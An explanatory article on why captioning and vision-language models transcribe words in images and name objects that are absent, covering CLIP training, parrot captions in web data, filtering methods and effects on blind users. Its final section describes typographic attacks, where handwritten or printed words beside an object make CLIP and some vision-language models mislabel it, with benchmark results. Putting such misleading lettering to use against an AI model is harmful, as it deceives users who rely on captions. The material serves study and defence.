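# Why image-captioning models copy text from pictures and invent objects that are absent

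## How a captioning model works and the two errors it makes

Image captioning models automatically write descriptions of pictures. Screen readers read these descriptions aloud to blind users, and search engines use them to find photographs. A captioning model may be built only for this task, or it may be a general vision-language model, such as GPT-4o or Gemini, that has been asked to describe an image. Vision-language models take images and text as input and write text. Both kinds of captioning model write fluent and often accurate captions, but they also make two well-documented errors. They repeat words that appear in the picture instead of describing what it shows, and they name objects that are not there.

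In an imaginary photograph, a white mug with the word TAXI in black capitals on its side stands on a kitchen counter next to a steel kettle, most of which is outside the frame. The photograph shows no fridge, sink or lamp. A good caption would be "a white mug and a kettle on a kitchen counter". If a model writes "a taxi", that is text copying. If it writes "a mug on a kitchen counter next to a fridge", the fridge is an invented object.

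### From pixels to a sentence

Most current models have three parts. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists them as a visual encoder, a connector and a language model.

The vision encoder turns pixels into lists of numbers, which contain no labels such as "mug". In LLaVA-1.5, an open model that researchers often use for experiments on invented objects, the encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of patches and produces a list of 1,024 numbers for each of the 576 patches. The encoder's layers mix information between patches, so the list for the mug's handle also contains some information about the counter and the lettering.

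The connector converts the lists into the language model's input format. LLaVA does this with a small network that converts each list separately. BLIP-2, another widely used model, has a module called a Q-Former that condenses the whole image into a few dozen lists. Condensing saves computation but can lose details, such as a kettle that is mostly out of frame.

The language model, or decoder, then receives the converted image, a prompt such as "Describe this image", and whatever it has written so far. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole caption is the product of these steps:

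$$p(\text{caption} \mid \text{image, prompt}) = \prod_{t} p(w_t \mid \text{image, prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. The decoder adds each chosen token to the input for the next step and ordinarily cannot remove it. Once the caption contains "fridge", the decoder is continuing a text about a kitchen with a fridge, and "with magnets on its door" becomes a likely next phrase. The captioning models of 2018 had smaller components and usually no prompt, but they also generated captions token by token in this way.

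### What CLIP contributes

Many vision encoders come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and it scores how well an image and a text match but does not generate text.

OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web, each with the text that accompanied it. One training step takes a batch of $N$ such pairs and computes the score $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every text $j$. That gives an $N$ by $N$ grid with the true pairs on the diagonal. For image $i$ the penalty is

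$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a learned number that sets how sharply differences in score count. The penalty is small when the image's own text scores well above all the others. The same calculation runs in the other direction, from each text to all the images, and training adjusts both encoders to bring the average penalty down. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs.

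Suppose the kitchen photograph is in a batch with the text "my new TAXI mug". The encoders must score this pair higher than the photograph paired with any of the 32,767 other texts. The mug's shape helps, but the lettering on it probably helps more, because other texts in the batch may mention mugs and hardly any will mention taxis. The penalty therefore pushes the encoders to record whatever distinguishes one pair from another, including lettering wherever web captions repeat the words in their pictures. It does much less to make them record the kettle, which the text doesn't mention.

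People who build captioning models usually discard CLIP's text encoder and connect its image encoder to a decoder. The image encoder keeps what it learned from the matching task, including the ability to read text.

### The language prior

The language prior is the set of probabilities the decoder would give the next token based on the words alone. The decoder usually starts as a language model trained on text, which already includes many descriptions of kitchens. Training on human captions adds to the prior, since people who describe kitchens often mention fridges. The model needs a prior to write grammatical sentences, and the prior also helps it guess sensibly at an object that is half out of view. It causes errors when the image provides little evidence to counter it.

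Probability theory gives the relation between the two exactly:

$$p(w \mid \text{image, text}) = p(w \mid \text{text}) \times \frac{p(\text{image} \mid w, \text{text})}{p(\text{image} \mid \text{text})}$$

The fraction on the right measures how much better or worse the caption fits the image once $w$ is added as the next word. The table gives an example for the caption so far "a mug on a kitchen counter next to a", with invented figures and only four candidates for $w$.

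| Next word | Probability from the text alone | Fit with the image | Probability from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| fridge | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| sink | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| kettle | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| lamp | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

"Kettle" fits the image better than "fridge" by two to one, but "fridge" fits the text better by ten to three, so "fridge" is more probable overall. If the kettle were in plain view and "kettle" fitted the image ten times better than it does in the table, its probability would rise to about 0.81 and that of "fridge" would fall to about 0.14.

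The caption then depends on the rule for picking a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so with the figures in the table it writes "fridge" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so it would write "fridge" in half of all captions and the correct "kettle" in three out of ten. When the kettle is in plain view, greedy decoding is always right, but sampling still names something absent in about 19% of captions. Changing the decoding rule can therefore raise or lower the number of invented objects without changing how the model processes the image.

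A real decoder does not compute the two middle columns separately. One network produces the final probabilities in a single calculation, so researchers have to estimate the prior's contribution indirectly, for instance by removing or degrading the image. Ren and colleagues give the standard account, in which compression and imperfect alignment weaken the evidence for an object, while frequent word combinations and the text already written continue to influence which word the decoder chooses. *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Rawte, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) adds inadequate training and mismatched annotations as possible causes and describes the causes as still debated.

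Weak visual evidence is common outside the laboratory. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four models on 1,859 photographs of household products that blind and low-vision people had taken. The best, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of the products correctly when the photograph had no defects. Its accuracy fell to 75% with blur, bad framing or rotation, and to 69% with several defects at once. These figures show how much such defects weaken the visual evidence, but not that the model filled the gap from its prior, because a caption that leaves out the brand name also counts as a failure.

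### Telling the two errors from their neighbours

In text copying, the embedded text, meaning the words visible in the image, replaces the description. Given a picture of a white mug with the word TAXI on it, the model may output only "TAXI", or it may treat the word as an object, as in "a taxi in a kitchen". The caption "a white mug with the word TAXI on it" is correct because it presents the word as a word and still describes the mug. "A mug with the word TAXES on it" is a different error, because the caption correctly treats the letters as text on the mug but misreads them.

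"A blue mug on a counter" has a wrong attribute, because the mug in the image is white. "A kitchen counter" omits the mug. Neither caption contains an invented object, which is an object named in the caption but absent from the image.

By that definition, the taxi in the kitchen is also an invented object, and a program that only compares a caption with a list of the objects present would count it as one. The two errors are worth separating because they probably need different remedies. Painting over the four letters in the photograph that prompted "taxi" would remove the cause of that error, but nothing comparable in the photograph prompted "fridge".

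Researchers call an invented object an object hallucination. Some critics prefer "confabulation" or "fabrication", because in medicine a hallucination is the experience of perceiving something that isn't there, whereas a model that writes "fridge" has only given a high probability to a token. The older word remains in use largely because early papers and standard tests have it in their titles.

"Hallucination" is loosely defined, so the hallucination rates in two papers may measure quite different things. This is a bigger practical problem than the word's connotations. Ren and colleagues include wrong categories, as well as attributes and actions that a model assigns to an absent object. Rawte and colleagues also include the omission of key details. They had four annotators label 2,000 captions of news photographs from the *New York Times* and sorted the errors into eight types. The errors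 included an invented building, a wrong count of people, and a misreading of the word GIRL on a sonogram as "julian".

### Readers who cannot check the picture

A sighted reader can look at the photograph and dismiss the fridge, but many of the people who depend on captions cannot. Facebook was already supplying automatic descriptions in the 2010s, and *Automatic Alt-text* (2017), a paper by the system's designers, reports a two-week trial with about 9,000 users of Apple's VoiceOver screen reader. People have since begun using such descriptions for groceries, medicines and post. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States in March 2025, and 77% used AI tools at least weekly to identify products. Only regular users of such tools could take part, so the figure does not represent blind people in general. Half of the respondents also turned to remote sighted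 helpers at least once a week.

*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2016) reports two studies of how blind people treat wrong captions. In one, six blind Twitter users thought aloud as they went through 14 tweets with images captioned by Microsoft's software. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had warned everyone beforehand that this would happen, but the warning made little difference. One tweet from Hillary Clinton, about whether "our best days are behind us", included a photograph of her walking on stage, which the software captioned as a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant supposed that the skateboarder must be an older man, which would make sense of the tweet. She had said earlier that she trusted captions only half the time and checked images with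 her daughter before sharing them, yet she thought she would probably have retweeted this one. Another participant said of captions in general, "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference".

The other study was an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people, who each judged ten tweets. MacLeod and colleagues varied how they worded the confidence in each caption. Some participants were told the chance that the caption was right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others the chance that it was wrong. Within each group, some got percentages and some got words. Overall trust in the captions averaged 3.9 out of 5 and did not differ between the groups. But when captions fitted badly with their tweets, participants who were told the chance of error trusted them less (1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale) and found them less helpful for understanding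 the image (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). Percentages and words worked equally well.

These effects are small and concern captions that sound odd. When captions suited their tweet, the same warning led people to rate them slightly *more* helpful, 4.0 against 3.8. MacLeod and colleagues consider this ideal. But two of the four well-fitting captions named something that was not in the picture: a bear where there were two otters, and broccoli on a plate of pasta with pesto. Objects that come from the language prior tend to suit their surroundings, because that is why the model added them. A reader might therefore question a caption that puts a taxi in a kitchen, but would have no reason to question one that wrongly mentions a fridge there.

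Captioning software was crude in 2016, and newer models describe photographs far better. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that ran on GPT-4o and collected 551 diary entries over two weeks. The app's first descriptions scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, against 1.96 for an older captioning model in the group's previous diary study. The participants, all experienced users of such tools, rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5.

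They also asked follow-up questions in 68% of the entries, and the app did much worse on these. About 22% of its answers contained hallucinations, rising to 34.6% for questions about text or graphics. The errors included wrong addresses, cooking times and doses of medicine, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Rawte and colleagues class misread words as the least severe errors, which is plainly wrong for a pill bottle, though it may be fair for news photographs.

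Careful users try to catch such mistakes. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, mention cross-checking as one of these users' workarounds and note that the errors are hard to detect without sight. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), 12 blind and low-vision people looked for an object recogniser's mistakes and found only about half of them.

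## Training captions that repeat the words in the picture

CLIP learns to read text in images only if its training captions repeat words that appear in those images. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) call these "parrot captions" and measure how common they are in LAION-2B, a public set of nearly two billion web images, each with the text that accompanied it online. Developers have trained many open models on LAION-2B, including OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. To find out what parrot captions do, Lin and colleagues also trained new models, including a captioning model, on selected parts of the set. A revised version of the paper appeared in 2024 at ECCV, a computer vision conference.

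### How many caption words are in the picture

The researchers ran text-recognition software on every image and compared the words it found with the words of the caption. Their overlap measure is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of caption words that also appear in the image}}{\text{number of caption words}}$$

where a repeated word counts once. If the photograph of the white mug has the caption "my new TAXI mug", one word in four appears in the image and the overlap is 0.25. A real caption from LAION-2B is "Everton Mints 150g Jar". If the label on the jar reads "Everton Mints", the overlap is 0.5, and if the label also gives the weight, it is 0.75. The measure treats all words alike, so a shared "the" counts as much as a shared "taxi". It also ignores any text that the caption leaves out. A newspaper page with a thousand words on it has an overlap of 1 if the caption is the headline.

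The software found text in 54.6% of the images. On average, 15.4% of a caption's words exactly matched words in its image. Because text-recognition software often gets a letter wrong, Lin and colleagues also counted near matches, which raised the figure to 30.5%. The paper's headline claim that images contain around 30% of their caption words comes from this second count. The true figure may well lie between the two, because exact matching misses words that the software misread, while near matching can pair different words.

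The 2023 version of the paper also says that over 90% of captions share at least one word with their image. This conflicts with its own table, which lists 664 million such images, or 61% of the images with text and 33% of all images. The 2024 version changes the figure to over 60% of captions for images with text.

Someone has to look at an image to tell whether it offers anything to learn from besides its text, because word counts cannot show this. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 image-caption pairs from LAION data by hand. In about 40% of them, text in the image matched the caption. About half of these, or 21% of the whole sample, had no other link between image and caption, and many were book covers. In the other half, the picture matched the caption as well, as with a wine bottle labelled "vintage" and captioned "vintage wine". A further 10% of the sample contained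 unrelated text, such as the name of a website.

### CLIP scores choose the data for the next CLIP

The makers of LAION-2B did not keep every pair they found. They computed a score for each one with OpenAI's CLIP and discarded pairs that scored below 0.28. The score is the cosine similarity of the two encoders' outputs:

$$\text{score}(i, t) = \frac{f(i) \cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(i) \rVert \, \lVert g(t) \rVert}$$

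Here $f(i)$ is the list of numbers the image encoder produces for image $i$, and $g(t)$ is the list the text encoder produces for text $t$. If CLIP gives an image a high score because its lettering matches the caption, the filter keeps more parrot captions. A new CLIP model trained on the filtered data then has more examples from which to learn to read. If developers use that model to filter the next dataset, the cycle repeats.

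To test whether text in an image raises the scores, Lin and colleagues erased it and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. In one version they erased only the words that also appeared in the caption, and in another they erased all text. As a control, they erased areas shaped like the text from other images, which removed a similar amount of the picture but not the words.

| Images | Average CLIP score |
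|---|---|
| With text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| Words shared with the caption erased | 0.299 |
| Control for shared words | 0.334 |
| All text erased | 0.297 |
| Control for all text | 0.326 |
| Without any text to begin with | 0.322 |

Erasing the shared words lowered the average score by 0.037, compared with 0.002 for the control. Even small lettering could have a large effect on the score. The unaltered images scored an average of 0.056 above the filter's threshold of 0.28, and without the shared words they scored 0.019 above it, so the lettering accounted for about two thirds of the margin.

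The control is imperfect because erasing the label on a jar also damages the picture of the jar, whereas an area borrowed from another image may fall on the background. Some images also scored higher after their text was erased, because the text, such as a watermark or a name on a bag, had nothing to do with the caption.

This shows that CLIP favours parrot captions, but not how much the CLIP filter raised the overlap in LAION-2B. Conceptual 12M gives some indication, because its makers selected web images by fixed rules instead of with CLIP. Using the same measure with exact matching, Lin and colleagues found an average overlap of 6.2% in Conceptual 12M, against 15.4% in LAION-2B. Part of the difference arises because fewer images in Conceptual 12M contain text, but even among images with text the overlap was 15.9% against 28.2%. The fixed rules may have removed parrot captions for other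 reasons, so the CLIP filter may not account for the whole gap. Some overlap would occur without the filter anyway, since people who post a book cover tend to type the title.

The next generation of models also seems to respond more strongly to printed words. The researchers printed single words on plain backgrounds and scored how well each image matched its word. OpenAI's CLIP averaged 0.317, and OpenCLIP, which learned from the filtered data, averaged 0.368. This fits the idea of a cycle, but the evidence is weak because OpenCLIP had five times as much training data and scores from separately trained models may not be on the same scale.

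### Retraining CLIP on selected captions

Lin and colleagues then trained small CLIP models from scratch, each on three million image-caption pairs selected in a different way. They tested the models on ImageNet, where a model has to pick the right label for a photograph out of 1,000. A model trained on randomly chosen pairs got 20.4% right. Training only on images without text raised accuracy to 22.8%, while training only on images with text lowered it to 7.1%.

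Text in the images was not enough to cause this drop. When every image contained text but none of it appeared in the caption, accuracy was 19.3%, almost as high as with randomly chosen pairs. When at least 30% of the caption words appeared in the image, accuracy was 3.1%, and when all of them did, it was 1.2%. This is probably because a model can match such pairs by reading alone, so it learns little about what things look like. But the sets also differ in other ways. Captions with high overlap tend to be short, and their images probably include more covers and posters and fewer photographs of the animals and objects in ImageNet's test.

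### What CIDEr measures

The experiment that bears most directly on captioning used BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, and scored its captions with CIDEr. This score compares a model's caption with several human captions of the same image. It looks at sequences of one to four words and gives more weight to sequences that are rare in the human captions. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets out the full formula. For sequences of $n$ words it is

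$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c) \rVert \, \lVert g^n(s_j) \rVert}$$

where $c$ is the model's caption and $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the human ones. The list $g^n(c)$ has one entry for each possible sequence of $n$ words. The entry is the sequence's share of the caption multiplied by a rarity weight:

$$\log \frac{\text{number of images}}{\text{number of images whose human captions contain the sequence}}$$

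A word that occurs in the captions of every image, as "a" nearly does, gets a weight of $\log 1 = 0$. The final score is the average over $n = 1, 2, 3, 4$. Published scores are rescaled, so they are not percentages and can exceed 100.

The score depends heavily on what the human captions mention. Suppose "white" has a weight of 2, "mug" 4, "taxi" 6 and every other word 0. The table shows the single-word part of the score, $\text{CIDEr}_1$, for three captions of the mug.

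| Model's caption | If the human caption is "a white mug" | If the human caption is "a white mug with TAXI on it" |
|---|---|---|
| a white mug | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| a white mug with TAXI on it | 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60 | 1.00 |
| a taxi | 0.00 | 0.80 |

A caption that correctly mentions the lettering loses 40% if the human caption leaves it out. If the human caption includes it, the wrong caption "a taxi" scores higher than the correct "a white mug". Longer sequences count against "a taxi" because it shares no pair of words with the human caption, but the copied word still gets credit.

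*CIDEr* (2014), the paper that introduced the score, reports a correlation of 0.98 with human judgement. That figure comes from comparing five captioning systems by how often each beat the others. It supports using CIDEr to rank whole systems, but does not show that the score detects a particular kind of error in a single caption.

### The BLIP experiment

Lin and colleagues pre-trained BLIP on three million pairs at a time and then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, for captioning. They tested it on COCO, a public set of everyday photographs with human captions, and on TextCaps, whose images contain text that the human captions refer to.

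| Three million pairs used for pre-training | CIDEr on COCO | CIDEr on TextCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 115.6 | 53.7 |
| Only images without text | 116.2 | 41.5 |
| Images with text, none of it in the caption | 116.3 | 44.6 |
| Only images with text | 108.9 | 92.1 |
| At least 30% of caption words in the image | 104.9 | 96.9 |
| All caption words in the image | 101.2 | 91.3 |

After pre-training on images that contained text, BLIP scored 7 points lower on COCO than after pre-training on images without text, and more than twice as high on TextCaps. The images in the third row also all contained text, but BLIP scored little better on TextCaps than after pre-training without any. BLIP therefore learned to write text down because captions repeated it, not just because the images contained it. The difference in scores remained after fine-tuning.

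More parrot captions did not keep improving BLIP's reading. In the most extreme selection, erasing the shared words lowered every image's CLIP score by at least 0.3, most of a typical score. After pre-training on this selection, BLIP scored 92.9 on COCO and 88.7 on TextCaps, both lower than after pre-training on ordinary images with text.

The experiment shows that the choice of captions changes what a captioning model writes, but not how often the model copies text in place of a description, because nobody counted copied words in its output. The rise on TextCaps could come from correct captions such as "a white mug with TAXI on it", from bare copies such as "a taxi", or from both. The fall on COCO could mean that BLIP inserted lettering that the human captions left out, or that it became worse at recognising objects, as the CLIP models did. Counting correct captions and bare copies separately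 would have settled this with little extra work. Tests with misleading labels, which name something other than the object they are attached to, come closer to isolating the copying error.

BLIP also learns to match images with text and to write captions during the same pre-training. The results therefore do not show whether parrot captions mainly affect the vision encoder, which could become better at recording letters, or the decoder, which could become more inclined to write them.

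### Filtering the training data

If parrot captions cause the problem, one remedy is to remove them before training. Lin and colleagues went further and discarded every image in which the software detected text. They also removed near-duplicates and kept only pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and a good score for visual appeal. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining 107 million pairs, about 5% of LAION-2B. The text-spotting score in the table is the average score for single words printed on plain backgrounds, and a lower score means the model reads text less.

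| Model | Training pairs | Text-spotting score | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP after text filtering | 107 million | 0.163 | 52.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 0.317 | 63.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 2 billion | 0.368 | 66.6% |
| CLIP on unfiltered web data | 1.28 billion | 0.338 | 45.9% |

The filter roughly halved the text-spotting score, but the new model was 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate than the two well-known ones. Those were trained on about 4 and 19 times as much data, so the table does not show that removing text reduced accuracy. Two other results suggest that it did not. The new model did better on ImageNet than the one trained on twelve times as many unfiltered pairs. With the amount of data held equal at 12 million pairs, a CLIP model reached 40.9% when trained on images without text and 36.0% when trained on random ones. The main drawback of such a filter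 is that it discards more than half of the available images before any other selection begins.

It also discards useful images, such as a wine bottle with "vintage" on its label, which still shows what a wine bottle looks like. Maini and colleagues had published a more selective filter, T-MARS, earlier in 2023. It locates text in an image without reading it, which takes about a tenth of the computation needed to recognise the words, and covers the text with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. Then it computes the CLIP score of the covered image with the original caption and drops the half of the pairs that score lowest. The model trains on the remaining images with their text intact. A book cover usually fails because little connects it to its caption once its title is covered, while the wine bottle has a good chance of passing.

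In a test on 500 hand-sorted image-caption pairs, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 in which the caption matched only the text in the image. It kept 46 of the 96 in which the caption matched both the text and the rest of the picture, whereas an existing filter that removes images with matching text kept 21. T-MARS also removed 76 of the 234 good pairs whose images contained no text, because CLIP scored them low for other reasons.

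In their training runs, a CLIP model trained on a pool of 64 million pairs without further filtering reached 26.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Keeping only the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores lowered this slightly to 25.7%, while covering the text before scoring raised it to 32.5%, with the same number of training steps each time. Stricter CLIP filtering therefore improved the data only when the text was covered. In a smaller experiment with artificial pairs, images linked to the caption only by their text did about as much harm as images with the wrong caption. Images that also matched the caption visually were as useful as images without text.

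Maini and colleagues did not train a captioning model, and the BLIP results are a reason for caution about applying such filters to one. Compared with pre-training on random images, pre-training on images without text raised BLIP's score on COCO by less than a point and lowered its score on TextCaps by 12 points. The small gain does not make up for that loss if a user wants to know what is written on a medicine bottle.

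### Captions that transcribe text on purpose

More recent projects have instead used a vision-language model to write new captions for the training images, with instructions to include the text. *Z-Image* (2025), a report from Alibaba on an image-generating model, describes a captioning model that first lists all the text in an image and then writes a caption that includes it in the original language. The developers found that listing the text first left out less of it than writing the caption in one step, especially when the text was long or dense. They include the text because an image generator learns to draw lettering from captions that transcribe it exactly. The longer captions contain all the text and also describe the objects, background and location. The developers also produce short captions, tags and imitation user requests so that the generator can handle the brief prompts people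 type.

*MetaCaptioner* (Lei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes a text-reading step for documents, infographics and screenshots, but not for ordinary photographs. One model sorts the images by type, several others describe different aspects of each, and a language model merges their descriptions into a caption.

Even with such a step, printed details can get lost. Lei and colleagues tested captions by having a language model use them to answer questions without seeing the image. Dividing the work between several models raised the score on charts from 54.4 to 57.8, but lowered it on infographics from 49.0 to 44.2. Also sorting the images by type raised the infographics score only to 45.0. Perhaps the merging step leaves out some of the words and figures the questions depend on.

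*Mage-VL* (2026), a report from Microsoft, describes the largest of these efforts, with about 350 million captions. GPT-5 graded trial captions for completeness, repetition, coherence and accurate transcription. A coding assistant revised the prompt over ten rounds, and a person approved or rejected each change. A model trained on the improved captions scored 5.6 points higher on questions about infographics and 3.8 points higher on a text-recognition test. It also gained 3.8 points on questions about real-world photographs, so better transcription did not weaken its general vision. But these gains do not isolate the effect of transcription, because the old prompt had also asked for it and the new one changed many other things.

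The new prompt also requires captions to state the text's role, such as a sign, label or watermark, which parrot captions leave out. "A white mug with the word TAXI on it" teaches a model that the word is on the mug, while "TAXI" alone doesn't show whether the picture contains a word or a vehicle. The prompt's ban on "appears to", "likely" and similar expressions is more questionable, because it makes captions describe a guess at a half-hidden kettle as confidently as a clearly visible one.

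The harm a copied word does also depends on how the model is trained. CLIP's penalty depends on how well a whole caption matches a whole image, so one distinctive word can be enough to keep it low. A decoder has a separate penalty for each token, which is high when the decoder gave that token a low probability. If the caption is "a white mug with the word TAXI on it", a model that reads perfectly but mistakes the mug for a bowl still has a high penalty at "mug", whereas it could predict the caption "TAXI" by reading alone. A full description that includes a transcription therefore trains both reading and object recognition, although its overlap score may be higher than that of many parrot captions.

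Transcribing text is most useful when people look at the image to read it, as with a medicine bottle, a letter or a chart. Transcription displaces description when the caption is short or the text has little to do with the scene. A photo agency's watermark on a picture of a beach may deserve a mention in a long caption, but in a six-word caption it uses up words needed to describe the beach.

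## A handwritten word beside an object

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI attached a paper label with the word "iPod" on it to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, CLIP was more confident in this answer than in its answer for the unlabeled apple. Goh, Olah and colleagues called this a typographic attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). Researchers still use the term for misleading words in images, although a mug with TAXI on it can cause the same error when no one means to deceive.

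CLIP classifies a photograph by scoring it against each label in a list and choosing the label with the highest score. It can therefore only give answers that are on the list, and the list did not include "an apple with a note that says iPod". Other people soon found that better-worded labels made such errors much rarer, which suggests that CLIP had recorded the apple as well as the word.

Goh and colleagues explain the error by what single units in CLIP's image encoder respond to. A unit is one of the many numbers that a layer of the network computes, and its value is high for some images and low for others. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the research, describes a unit that responds to a picture of a spider, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Another responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". Leaving aside how CLIP combines different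 parts of an image, the score for a label is roughly proportional to a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(\text{label}) \propto \sum_{k} a_k \, w_k(\text{label})$$

Here $a_k$ is the response of unit $k$ to the image, and $w_k$ is a weight that depends on the label. If dollar signs and a piggy bank both raise the same $a_k$, they both raise the score for "piggy bank". Dollar signs drawn over a photograph of a dog can therefore make the model label the photograph "piggy bank".

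Goh and colleagues measured how often this works by writing a word in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Writing "trash" changed the top answer to "waste container" in 95.4% of them, although the letters altered less than 8% of the pixels. "Meow" produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5%, so the written word doesn't have to name the wrong answer. The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so a typical word would succeed less often.

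### One photograph in three versions

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using 1,162 photographs of objects, each with an unrelated English word handwritten on a sticky note beside it. In one, a clock sits next to the word "taxi". Nine people took the photographs with nine different phones in homes, shops and streets. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases.

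The researchers made two altered copies of each photograph. In the blank version, they covered the writing with the colour of the note. In the digital version, they replaced the handwriting with the same word in a standard typeface, keeping the colour of the original ink.

The object, the lighting and the note are the same every time. If a model recognises the clock beside the blank note but answers "taxi" when that word is written on it, the word must have caused the error. An unclear photograph, or a note that hid part of the clock, would also lower the score on the blank version. Because the writing is beside the object, removing it leaves the object intact, which the erasure in Lin and colleagues' test did not always do. The digital version shows whether researchers can add lettering by computer instead of taking new photographs. Comparing it with the blank version is also fairer in one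 respect, because both are edited images and the original is not.

Each model had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would score 50%. For CLIP-type models, the researchers checked which of the two labels matched the image better, averaging over 32 phrasings such as "a bright photo of a clock". They gave models that write text a question with the two answers as options (a) and (b), in random order.

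Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower on average with the handwritten word than with the blank note. Thirteen of the models, all from small training runs, lost less than a point. They got only 73% to 91% right even with the blank note and had probably never learned to recognize written words. Without them, the average drop would be about 30 points.

The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336, the CLIP encoder inside the LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested, fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. It labelled two photographs out of three with the word instead of the object. The table compares it with models that write text. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

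| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| LLaVA 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
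| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital words are just as effective as handwritten ones, which is roughly true for models that write text but not for CLIP-type models. Digital words lowered the accuracy of CLIP-type models by 36 points on average, compared with 26 for handwritten words, so tests with digital lettering exaggerate the effect a handwritten note would have on these models.

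### Does a larger decoder help?

Westerhoff and colleagues also conclude that a larger decoder makes a model less susceptible. The LLaVA results offer some support, because the 34B model scored 26 points higher than the 7B model with the same vision encoder. But the 13B model did no better than the 7B one, and a LLaVA model with an 8B decoder from the Llama 3 family scored only 39.5%. The decoders come from different families, so they differ in more than size.

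Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, fits the claim even less well. The 12B model was better than the 4B model at recognising objects beside a blank note, but 6 points worse when the note had a handwritten word on it. The two tied on digital words. Only the 27B model did much better. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 14 points below LLaVA 34B. A much larger decoder often helps, but size alone is a poor predictor of a model's score.

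Larger models resist the word even though they can read it. Westerhoff and colleagues cite scores of 69.3% for LLaVA 34B and 63.8% for a 7B version on TextVQA, a test with questions about text in photographs. A decoder can apparently learn to read a word without taking it as the name of the object beside it.

The researchers suspect that the smaller models' weakness comes from the vision encoder. To test this, they trained a 7B LLaVA model with a different CLIP-type encoder, which by itself had scored 74.8% on the handwritten notes, against 33.9% for the usual encoder. The new model scored 45.5%, compared with 54.7% for the original LLaVA. It was also worse with blank notes, so the new encoder may have worked less well with the rest of the model. The researchers tried only one small decoder and did not tune the training.

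Google built all three sizes of Gemma 3 on the same image encoder, a SigLIP model closely related to CLIP. SigLIP encoders of the same size as this one scored at least 84% on the handwritten notes by themselves, while Gemma 3 12B scored 52.0%. Much of Gemma 3 12B's error therefore seems to arise after the encoder.

### The same encoder trained on different data

Training data had a large effect even when the architecture stayed the same. The OpenCLIP project has trained one mid-sized encoder, ViT-B-16, on many datasets. Several are subsets of CommonPool, a large collection of image-caption pairs from the web.

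| Training data for ViT-B-16 | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, captions that mention an ImageNet category | 98.4% | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| CommonPool, filtered by the rules used for LAION-2B | 97.6% | 79.2% |
| CommonPool, pairs with high CLIP scores | 98.5% | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |

Training only on pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated highly lowered the new model's score by 17.5 points. The pool and the amount of training were the same, so this comparison is stronger evidence than the earlier one between OpenCLIP and OpenAI's CLIP that CLIP filters pass on the tendency to read text in images. A larger encoder trained on more data showed the same pattern, scoring 74.7% without a filter and 57.6% with the CLIP filter.

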